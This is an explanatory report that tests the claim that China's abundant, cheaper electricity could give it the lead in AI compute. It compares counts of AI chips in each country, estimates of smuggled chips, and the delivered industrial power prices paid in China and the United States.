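# Could China's surplus electricity and cheaper industrial power shift the balance of AI compute?

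## The claim that cheap power could give China the compute lead, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained and run on specialised processors called AI chips. Data centres hold thousands of these chips and use large amounts of electricity for computing and cooling. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and China's Huawei makes a competing series called Ascend. A country's AI compute capacity is the total number of calculations per second that its installed AI chips can perform.

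The United States leads China by that measure, but China has far more electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American total, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Since mid-2025, several executives and analysts have argued that this electricity could give China the lead in AI compute, with some saying it could happen within a few years.

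The strongest form of the argument starts with American export controls, which restrict China's access to the best Nvidia chips. Chinese companies therefore rely on domestic chips that are slower and use more electricity for the same work. That would be a serious handicap if power were scarce, but China has so much cheap power that its companies can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. American companies have better chips but can't get enough electricity to run them all. China also builds power plants much faster than the United States, so on this argument its position improves every year, and it would have more total compute by about 2030.

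### Who made the claim, and what they stood to gain

One of the best-known early versions of the claim came from Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China. After touring China's AI hubs, she wrote on X in August 2025 that people there treated energy availability "as a given" and that power for data centres was a "solved problem". Roytburg (2025) noted in *AI experts return from China stunned* that Ma said she was no energy expert, and her conclusion rested on meetings and conversations with insiders. Roytburg found firmer support in David Fishman, who has tracked Chinese electricity for years. He said that China has consistently kept at least twice the generating capacity it needs, and that its planners see data centres as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply". Both had something to promote. Ma's business covers Chinese technology, and Fishman was arguing for public financing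 of long-term power projects, which he thinks private American investors will not fund by themselves.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He called the difference the "electron gap", a phrase OpenAI had used a month earlier in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), and urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. He warned that the gap put America's advantage in AI at risk, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that China will pull ahead. The letter also asked for wider tax credits covering AI servers and data centres, federal grants and loans for makers of grid equipment, and faster permits. OpenAI then had nearly seven gigawatts of American data centres planned under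 its Stargate programme, so most of these measures would also have cut its own costs and delays.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the claim most bluntly. "China is going to win the AI race," he told the Financial Times on 5 November 2025, contrasting new regulation in American states with Chinese energy subsidies. "Power is free," he added, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025). That was an exaggeration, since the subsidies were discounts. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) reports that local governments had begun cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres, after technology companies complained about the cost of running inefficient domestic chips.

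Huang backed away from the remark within hours, telling the news site Axios that China was "nanoseconds behind America". Nvidia had a large financial stake in the subject. Axios's *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that Washington was still barring the company from selling its most advanced chips to China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion. A month later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he joked that the remark had been "a very good headline" and gave a more careful account. He said that China had twice America's energy and built faster, while the United States was "generations ahead" on chips (CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

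The idea still has supporters. In July 2026 the economist Andy Xie argued in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so competition depends on the price of the service, and therefore on the output and cost of electricity. In September Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described electricity as Washington's "shortest stave", meaning its weakest point. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. But Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* concludes that the panic "looks overblown", partly because China had been slower than the United States to bring new computing power online, despite having so much electricity.

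### Five premises

The argument bundles together five premises, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

| Premise | Step that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chinese power is cheaper | Comparing what data centres pay for electricity |
| China has power to spare | Estimating how much spare power China has |
| Power can make up for weaker chips | Working out how much compute extra power can buy |
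| Electricity limits the American build-out | Judging whether electricity limits the American build-out |
| All this acts before about 2030 | Projecting the balance to 2030 |

Two more steps are to count the AI compute each country has now and to check how much of China's public computing capacity is being used. The argument relies on both numbers without establishing them.

There is less dispute about whether Chinese power is cheaper than about how much cheaper it is. Huang guessed at CSIS that American power costs four to eight times as much as subsidised Chinese power, while Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters put China's industrial power bills 30% lower on average. The two estimates have very different implications for a company deciding where to run its chips.

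American officials and industry analysts accept much of the premise about the American build-out. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, warned that failure to fix the grid would "slow down AI", in remarks that Nvidia published as *Powering the Next American Century*. His department was promoting gas, nuclear and coal plants at the time. *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026), from Taiwan's DIGITIMES, lists electricity supply and local politics as major constraints on American data centres. But constraints that delay some projects can still allow very fast growth, and the claim is true only if they slow growth enough for China to catch up.

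Timing matters because almost any manufacturing gap can close eventually. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, granted that China would eventually be able to out-manufacture everybody and asked about the next few years instead. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Huang had said at CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%. If these figures held, China would gain by a factor of about 1.6 each year (2 ÷ 1.25) and would close a tenfold gap in roughly five years, just after 2030. But Huang's growth rates cover all kinds of chips, so for AI chips this calculation shows only how much the date depends on the assumptions.

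### The electricity terms

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up power and energy. Power is a rate, measured in watts. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts and a gigawatt is a billion, which OpenAI describes as roughly enough for a small American city. Energy is power multiplied by time, and is usually measured in kilowatt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours in five hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, because a year has 8,760 hours. Its owner pays for the kilowatt-hours it uses, but it can't open unless a gigawatt of power is available.

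Installed capacity is the maximum output of power plants under ideal conditions, in gigawatts. Plants rarely run at full output all year, so engineers also use the capacity factor, which is a plant's average output as a share of its installed capacity. According to the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, the country had 1,281 gigawatts of large-scale capacity at the end of 2025 and generated 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours that year. At full output all year, those plants would have produced about 11,220 billion kilowatt-hours, so their average capacity factor was 39%. This is a slight underestimate because some of the plants opened partway through the year.

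The capacity factor varies a great deal by type of plant. Lesser (2025) gives American averages for 2024 of 23% for solar, 34% for wind and just under 60% for efficient gas plants. At those averages, one gigawatt of solar panels yields about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and one gigawatt of efficient gas plants yields more than 5 billion. The ratio of new capacity, such as 429 gigawatts to 51, therefore equals the ratio of new electricity only if both countries built the same mix of plants. Reuters reports that in 2024 China had about three times America's installed capacity but only a little over twice its generation, so China generated less electricity per gigawatt than America did.

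Firm capacity is the output a grid operator can rely on at the hour of highest demand. It differs from the capacity factor. A gas plant may sit idle for much of the year and still be ready when needed. Lesser puts availability above 90% for gas plants in steady use. A solar farm contributes nothing to a peak that comes after dark.

Reserve margin is the amount by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, uses this definition and cautions that the measure works poorly where energy itself can run short, as when dams lack water. The margin also depends heavily on which capacity is counted. A grid with a peak demand of 100 gigawatts and 190 gigawatts of installed capacity has a margin of 90% if all of that capacity counts. But if 80 gigawatts of it is solar and demand peaks at eight on a winter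 evening, firm capacity is at most 110 gigawatts and the margin is at most 10%.

Fishman told Roytburg that China's reserve margin has never dipped below 80 to 100%, against about 15% for a typical American regional grid. The Chinese figure seems to be based on installed capacity. If the American one is based on something closer to plants' dependable output, the two are not comparable, and the real difference is smaller than it looks. A data centre needs spare power, meaning firm supply that is left after all other users have taken theirs, in a place where the data centre can connect to it.

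### From electricity to calculations

Inside a data centre, transformers and power supplies convert grid electricity into the low-voltage current that chips use. Each chip contains billions of tiny switches called transistors, and every multiplication or addition flips some of them. Each flip uses a very small amount of energy, and so does moving data between the chip and its memory. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove.

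The energy per unit of compute is the electricity that the whole system uses for a given number of calculations, cooling included. An inefficient chip has a high figure, so the same gigawatt buys fewer calculations. Dividing the available power by the energy per unit of compute gives the most calculations per second that the power can support. (The units work out: a watt is one joule of energy per second, so watts divided by joules per calculation leave calculations per second.) The installed chips set a separate ceiling, however much power is on hand. What a country can really use follows from both:

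*Usable compute = utilisation rate × the smaller of (what the available chips can do, what the available power can run)*

The utilisation rate is the share of computing capacity that does paid or useful work over a period. When there is too little power to run all the chips, the rate should cover only the chips that have power. Otherwise the calculation counts the shortage twice, once as missing electricity and again as idle chips.

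In a hypothetical example of this relation, countries A and B use identical chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and both have a utilisation rate of 60%.

| Case | Chips installed | Power available | Chips the power can run | Chips' worth of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 100,000 | 300 MW | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| A doubles its power | 100,000 | 600 MW | 400,000 | 60,000 |
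| B at the start | 400,000 | 300 MW | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| B adds 100,000 chips | 500,000 | 300 MW | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| B adds 150 MW | 400,000 | 450 MW | 300,000 | 180,000 |

Country A gains nothing from 300 extra megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) because it lacks the chips to use them. Country B already has more chips than it can power, so another 100,000 would add nothing, while 50% more power would raise its useful work by 50%.

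If country A instead has weaker chips, which draw the same 1.5 kilowatts but do a third of the work, it needs 300,000 of them and 450 megawatts to get back to where it started. It has enough electricity, with 600 megawatts available, but it also needs 200,000 more chips. Whether China's power can make up for weaker chips therefore depends on how many chips it can manufacture or import, which electricity statistics don't measure.

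The relation doesn't include the price of electricity, and a lower price doesn't itself add chips or power. It helps indirectly, by leaving a company more money for chips, if there are chips to buy, or by making it worthwhile to run older chips that would otherwise lose money.

Both halves of the example have real counterparts. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft disclosed in late 2025 that it had Nvidia-type processors "sitting in inventory" because it lacked the power to run them. Power was therefore the smaller limit for one very large American company at one moment, but this doesn't show that the same was true of the whole country.

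The Chinese counterpart comes from Huang. When Patel pressed him on China's inferior chips, Huang replied that an abundance of energy "makes up for chips" and that China could put together four or ten times as many. As evidence, he said that China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered". Huang was arguing more broadly that export controls achieve little, and he also said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang "tries to have many things both ways". Huang maintained that Chinese factories already make AI chips by the million. But if the empty buildings are as he described them, they are in the same position as country A, and another gigawatt would not add any compute there until someone delivered the chips.

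## Counting the AI compute each country has

Neither country publishes a register of its AI chips, so analysts have to estimate the totals. The main estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because analysts chose to count different things.

### How analysts arrive at a total

Most current estimates draw on *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It starts with the sales that chip companies report, fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports, and divides the chips among groups of buyers. Because an old chip may do a small fraction of the work of a new one, the database converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), or multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The conversion compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second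 at its peak. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time.

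Other analysts look for the data centres themselves, using company announcements and satellite images. A 2025 survey of this kind put the United States' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at 15%. Those shares are out of date, though people still quote them, and they covered only large clusters that researchers had found. The Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, also uses cluster data and warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

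If a Chinese state company builds a cluster without announcing it, a survey of known clusters will miss it. A count of sales is more likely to include it, because the chips still appear in a supplier's deliveries. But the sales data in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and leave out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts maker by maker, attributes about 200,000 H100e in all to these smaller companies, or 1% of the world's stock. Sales counts also include chips that are not yet in use, since a chip can spend weeks or months in transit and installation.

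Counting only large clusters still makes sense for some purposes, because training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100e. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

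### Why gigawatts double China's share

Energy analysts usually measure data centres in gigawatts, which gives China a much larger share of AI compute than measuring in H100 equivalents (H100e). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch's ownership data to estimate that China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e.

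Both figures describe the same chips. If China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the computing speed, each gigawatt in China supports about 40% as many calculations as a gigawatt elsewhere. (China's ratio of compute to power is 5 ÷ 11.5, or 0.43, and the rest of the world's is 95 ÷ 88.5, or 1.07.) This is mainly because export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from using the most advanced manufacturing processes.

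Counting compute in gigawatts therefore gives a country a larger share if its chips are less efficient. If China replaced all its chips with new ones that ran at the same speed but used twice the power, its share in gigawatts would rise from 11.5% to almost 21%, with no increase in the calculations it could do per second.

Some of the inefficiency comes from an American chip, Nvidia's H20. To comply with export controls, Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed far more than its power consumption. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100e.

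H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak arithmetic speed on paper and ignore memory, networking and software. They understate the H20's usefulness for answering users with a finished model, a job where its fast memory matters a great deal. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for that job. H100-equivalents probably overstate Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to fall further short of Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

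Totals in calculations per second are also ambiguous unless they state the precision, because chips run faster at lower precision. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. An H100 manages about two petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and one in 16-bit, so that total equals about 800,000 H100e if it was measured in 8-bit and 1.6 million if it was measured in 16-bit.

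Some published counts contain larger mistakes. The data site Voronoi reported that ten countries had 79 million H100e, about four times Epoch's worldwide total at the end of 2025. It also equated this with 79 exaFLOPS, but at one petaFLOPS each, 79 million H100s would deliver 79,000 exaFLOPS.

### Converting a gigawatt in each country

The world's average ratio of compute to power is a fair stand-in for the United States' ratio, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Epoch counted 15 million H100e worldwide, which require over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch's power figures cover only the chips' rated power. A whole data centre draws about twice as much, because it also powers servers, networking and cooling.

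For China, the ratio of compute to power comes from the Horinger data centre, whose 81,000 H100e run on 170 megawatts of IT power. That figure covers the computing equipment but not the cooling, so the calculation below adds an assumed 20% for cooling and other losses.

| | United States (world ratio) | China (Horinger ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 15 million H100e | 81,000 H100e |
| Published power figure | 10 GW, chips only | 0.170 GW, computing equipment |
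| Allowance for everything else | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Power for the whole data centre | 20 GW | 0.204 GW |
| H100e per gigawatt | 750,000 | about 400,000 |

The American figure passes a rough check. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and dividing 20 million H100e by that capacity gives about 670,000 per gigawatt. The Chinese figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, since Horinger uses Huawei chips and the many H20s elsewhere in China provide fewer H100e per gigawatt.

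The allowances matter as much as the chips. Taking the American ratio from chip ratings and the Chinese ratio from whole data centres would give 1.5 million against 400,000, overstating the American advantage by a factor of two.

### Existing stock and yearly additions

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, prefers to compare what each country is adding. In August 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he said that 70% of the AI data centre capacity then being added, measured in watts, was in the United States and under 10% was in China. In 2022, by his account, the American share was 45 to 50% and the Chinese share was 30 to 35%.

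He also put the world's additions for 2026 at 30 gigawatts. That gives the United States 21 gigawatts and China less than 3, a ratio of at least 7 to 1. At the conversion rates above, the United States would add about 16 million H100e and China at most 1.2 million, a ratio of at least 13 to 1. The real ratio is probably higher, because the American rate is based on chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025, and Dylan Patel said that the newest American chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation.

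Production figures point the same way. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, totaling 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips but 26 times as much compute. These figures don't measure how much compute each country has, because they cover only two companies and Nvidia sells worldwide. Google is another large American supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce all year.

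The world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that recent additions soon make up most of it. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 70% of all AI compute is less than a year old, so China's large share of the additions in 2022 now adds very little to its share of the total. For the same reason, China's position could change within a year or two if its share of new chips rose sharply.

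### Location, ownership and use

A company in one country can own a chip that is installed in another and used by customers in a third. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those chips count towards Singapore's total by ownership and China's by use, while some of them count towards Malaysia's by location.

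Epoch's ownership data use the first rule, counting rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. But the claim about cheap Chinese electricity depends on where chips are located, so the right total for it is every working AI chip inside China, whoever made it and however it arrived. That total includes chips smuggled into Shenzhen, which run on Chinese power, but not chips that Chinese engineers use in Malaysia, which run on Malaysian power.

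In October 2026, Epoch AI published a count of AI compute by location, based on customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Counting compute by who uses it is the better way to judge what Chinese companies can build, and it gives a much larger total. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips abroad, more than they get from any other source. This is the least certain part of its count, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest single unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves China's ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The estimate also includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals.

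In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. It also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where it saw a high risk of chips being diverted, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Earlier counts of the chips Chinese developers rent may therefore be too high.

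Rhodium Group counts the compute installed in the United States but, for China, all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is located. It finds a gap of six to seven times for 2027, before any tighter enforcement. This is a reasonable way to compare what each side can use, but some chips could be counted twice because Chinese companies can legally use data centres in the United States.

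### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started with indictments and news investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100e had been diverted or had disappeared by the end of 2025. Epoch discounted the weaker allegations, then scaled up the total to get about 530,000 H100e, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

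The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. The allegations are also uncertain. Megaspeed accounts for almost 40% of the allegedly smuggled computing power because Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

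Trade statistics suggest that a good deal of smuggling took place. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches are common in trade data, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach.

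The same article puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) had published that figure three weeks earlier and noted that it excludes the chips Nvidia designed for China. The figure equals about 1.1 million H100e at the American rate if it refers to whole data centres, or twice as many if it refers to the chips alone. Both totals are well above Epoch's central estimate, though that estimate stops at the end of 2025.

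Counting smuggled chips also narrows the gap between China's share in H100e and its share in gigawatts, because smugglers prefer the best chips. Adding 660,000 H100e of them raises China's share of the 2025 stock from 5% to about 8% in H100e and from 11.5% to about 14% in gigawatts. The figure of just over 5% that Epoch AI (2026) published excludes smuggled chips, which it added to its ownership data three weeks later, on 30 April.

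### A plausible range for China

With a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the three ways of counting give these results:

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| All chips inside China (Epoch AI's legal and domestic total plus its smuggling range) | 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) | 9% (7 to 14%) |
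| All chips Chinese companies can use, including rentals abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14% (9 to 24%) |

The middle row is the relevant one for the electricity claim. Its central figure is close to the 10% in Epoch's customs data, and ChinaTalk's count also comes to 1.8 million without the rented chips. These estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, it has about eight times as much as China, or between five and ten times as much across the range for China.

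More recent totals are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews relayed the study from the South China Morning Post in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). At Emberson's rate, the world's stock would have passed 50 million H100e by October, and China's share would be about 9%. Dividing China's total by the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would give 23%, which is too high because the world's stock has grown since then.

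The institute also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI models. That is a wider lead than in any of these totals, which is possible because a country doesn't use all its chips for the same work.

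## Comparing what data centres pay for electricity

The argument for China depends on its data centres paying far less for electricity than American ones. Published estimates of the difference range from Huang's factor of four to eight in China's favour to figures in which large Chinese users pay more than American ones. Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of price, such as a wholesale price with a delivered one, or the price at a remote hub with a national average. A fair comparison uses delivered prices from about the same date, for the same class of customer and at one exchange rate, and compares averages with averages and hubs with hubs.

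### What a delivered price includes

Chinese grid companies publish monthly tariffs for businesses that don't buy power directly on the market. These tariffs show how little of the bill is for electricity itself. The figures below are for a large user connected at 220 kilovolts in Henan, a province in central China, and come from the June 2026 tariff posted by the Pingdingshan government.

| Part of the bill | Yuan per kWh |
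|---|---|
| Electricity bought by the grid company | 0.319 |
| Losses in transmission | 0.016 |
| Network charge | 0.103 |
| System fee | 0.118 |
| Government levies | 0.029 |
| Price per kWh | 0.585 |
| Demand charge, for a steady user | 0.046 |
| Delivered price | 0.631 |

The system fee pays for pumped-storage dams and for coal and gas plants to stand ready, according to the notes to a Guangdong tariff from the Shantou government. The demand charge is 30.5 yuan a month for each kilowatt of a customer's peak demand. Its cost per kilowatt-hour depends on the customer's load factor, or average demand as a share of peak demand. A data centre with a load factor of 90% spreads the charge over 657 hours a month (0.9 × 730) and pays 0.046 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The average large user in Henan has a load factor of 46% and pays 0.091 yuan. Industrial averages therefore overstate what a data centre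 would pay on the same tariff.

Prices also change through the day. In Shaanxi, a large user connected at 110 kilovolts paid 0.889 yuan at peak times in February 2026 and 0.331 in the cheapest hours, according to the tariff on the Baqiao district government's website. The peak price is as far above the ordinary rate of 0.610 as the cheapest price is below it, so a data centre that runs round the clock pays close to the ordinary rate.

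Wholesale prices are misleading because the electricity bought by the grid company makes up only half of Henan's delivered price. The Guangdong Power Exchange Center (2026) reports that users in Guangdong, China's largest coastal manufacturing province, paid an average of 0.380 yuan on its market in 2025, 14.2% less than the year before. Before other charges, that is about as cheap as the discounted power in the far west. Losses and levies raise it to 0.42 yuan, and network, system and demand charges as high as Henan's would raise it to about 0.69. The last figure is a rough estimate because each province sets its own charges. In a national table from 2023, also posted by the Pingdingshan government, the network charge for a large steady user was about 0.22 yuan in Beijing and 0.15 in Henan.

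Chinese electricity tariffs include 13% value-added tax, which most businesses can reclaim, so a company's real cost is about 11% below the published price. News reports in November 2025 converted 0.4 yuan to 5.6 US cents, at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. By August 2026 the rate was about 6.76, making 0.4 yuan worth 5.9 cents. The conversions below use the later rate and include the tax unless otherwise noted.

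### What American data centres pay

The official American price is the money utilities collect from a class of customers, divided by the kilowatt-hours sold to them. The EIA says this price covers generation, transmission, distribution, taxes and fees. Industrial customers paid 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Commercial customers paid 14.47 cents.

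Data centres fit neither the commercial nor the industrial class well, and utilities decide which class a customer belongs to. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and the EIA attributes much of the recent growth in the state's commercial electricity sales to them. Virginia and North Dakota were the only states where commercial customers paid less per kilowatt-hour than industrial ones in 2024, according to the EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector*. In Virginia, this is probably because data centres, which cost little to serve for each kilowatt-hour, pull the commercial average down.

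A better guide is a quarterly survey by the consulting firm Brubaker & Associates. It calculates what about 30 utilities in the south-eastern United States would charge a customer that draws 50 megawatts with a load factor of 90% and connects directly to the transmission network, as a medium-sized data centre might. The *January 2026 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2026) reports an average of 7.0 cents before sales tax. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, charged 7.5 cents, and Entergy charged 5.0 cents in its part of eastern Texas.

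At these rates, a steady 50-megawatt user in Virginia or Texas would pay about a quarter less than the official state average for industrial customers. Virginia's average was 10.28 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first three months of 2026, according to *Virginia Electricity Rates*, a website that republishes EIA data. Texas's was 6.67 cents in December 2025, according to YCharts' *Texas Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price*.

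Virginia's prices have risen quickly. The same hypothetical customer would have paid Dominion 5.1 cents in July 2024, according to Brubaker & Associates, so its price rose 47% in 18 months. Across all of Virginia's customers, prices in February 2026 were 26.3% higher than a year earlier, according to Facilities Dive (2026).

Part of the pressure on prices comes from the auctions in which the regional grid, PJM, pays power plants to be available. The American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class* reports that the auction price rose by 833% in one year and another 22% the next, to $329 per megawatt per day. For a steady user paying the full price, the two increases together raised the cost from about 0.1 to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

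From January 2027, Dominion's largest new customers will also have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the network capacity they reserve, even if they use less. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but draws only 60 will pay for 85, which raises its network cost per unit of demand by about 40%. The survey's prices are therefore more accurate for a full data centre than for one still filling up.

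### Averages against averages, hubs against hubs

Bank of America's estimate, cited by Reuters, that electricity is 30% cheaper in China than in the United States conflicts with International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates for energy-intensive industries, such as metals and chemicals. Dawn reported the 2024 prices from the IEA, an intergovernmental body, as 7.7 cents in China and 6.3 cents in the United States, which makes Chinese power 22% more expensive. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* describes a similar pattern for 2025, with European prices about double American prices but only about 50% above Chinese prices.

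Much of the conflict comes from which American customers are used for comparison. The EIA's industrial average for 2024 was higher, at 8.13 cents, because it includes many small factories as well as smelters. Against that average, the IEA's Chinese price is 5% lower instead of 22% higher. To be 30% lower, the Chinese price would have to be about 5.7 cents, roughly what power sold for on Guangdong's market before network charges. Bank of America may therefore have used market prices, or prices from the cheaper provinces, but Reuters doesn't give the bank's method.

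The official tariffs fit the IEA's figure better. Henan's June price of 0.631 yuan comes to 7.8 cents without value-added tax, at the 2024 exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. By August, according to the Pingdingshan government, the tariff for the same customer had risen to 0.637 yuan before the demand charge, or 0.683 with it. The network charge had fallen slightly, so the increase came from other parts of the bill. These are default tariffs, and a large data centre that negotiates its own supply may pay less.

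Electricity is cheaper in hubs such as Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts power prices there at 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about half of Henan's. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, and Alibaba runs nearly half of the city's data centres. The table compares the main prices.

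| Place and customer | Date | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| United States, industrial average | August 2026 | 9.6 |
| Virginia, industrial average | January to March 2026 | 10.3 |
| Virginia, steady 50 MW user | January 2026 | 7.5 |
| Texas, industrial average | December 2025 | 6.7 |
| Eastern Texas, steady 50 MW user | January 2026 | 5.0 |
| Henan, large steady user on the default tariff | August 2026 | 10.1 |
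| Shaanxi, large steady user on the default tariff | February 2026 | 9.7 |
| Guangdong, rough estimate | 2025 | about 10 |
| Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, with discounts | November 2025 | 5.9 |
| Ulanqab, data centres | August 2026 | 4.4 to 5.2 |

On average, then, large steady users in China don't pay clearly less than those in the United States. Between individual hubs, the gap varies. The middle of Ulanqab's range (4.8 cents) is 36% below the price in Virginia but almost the same as the price in eastern Texas. If Ulanqab's figure includes value-added tax, the discount without tax is about 43% against Virginia and 15% against eastern Texas. The comparison also assumes that Ulanqab's price covers the whole bill, which isn't certain.

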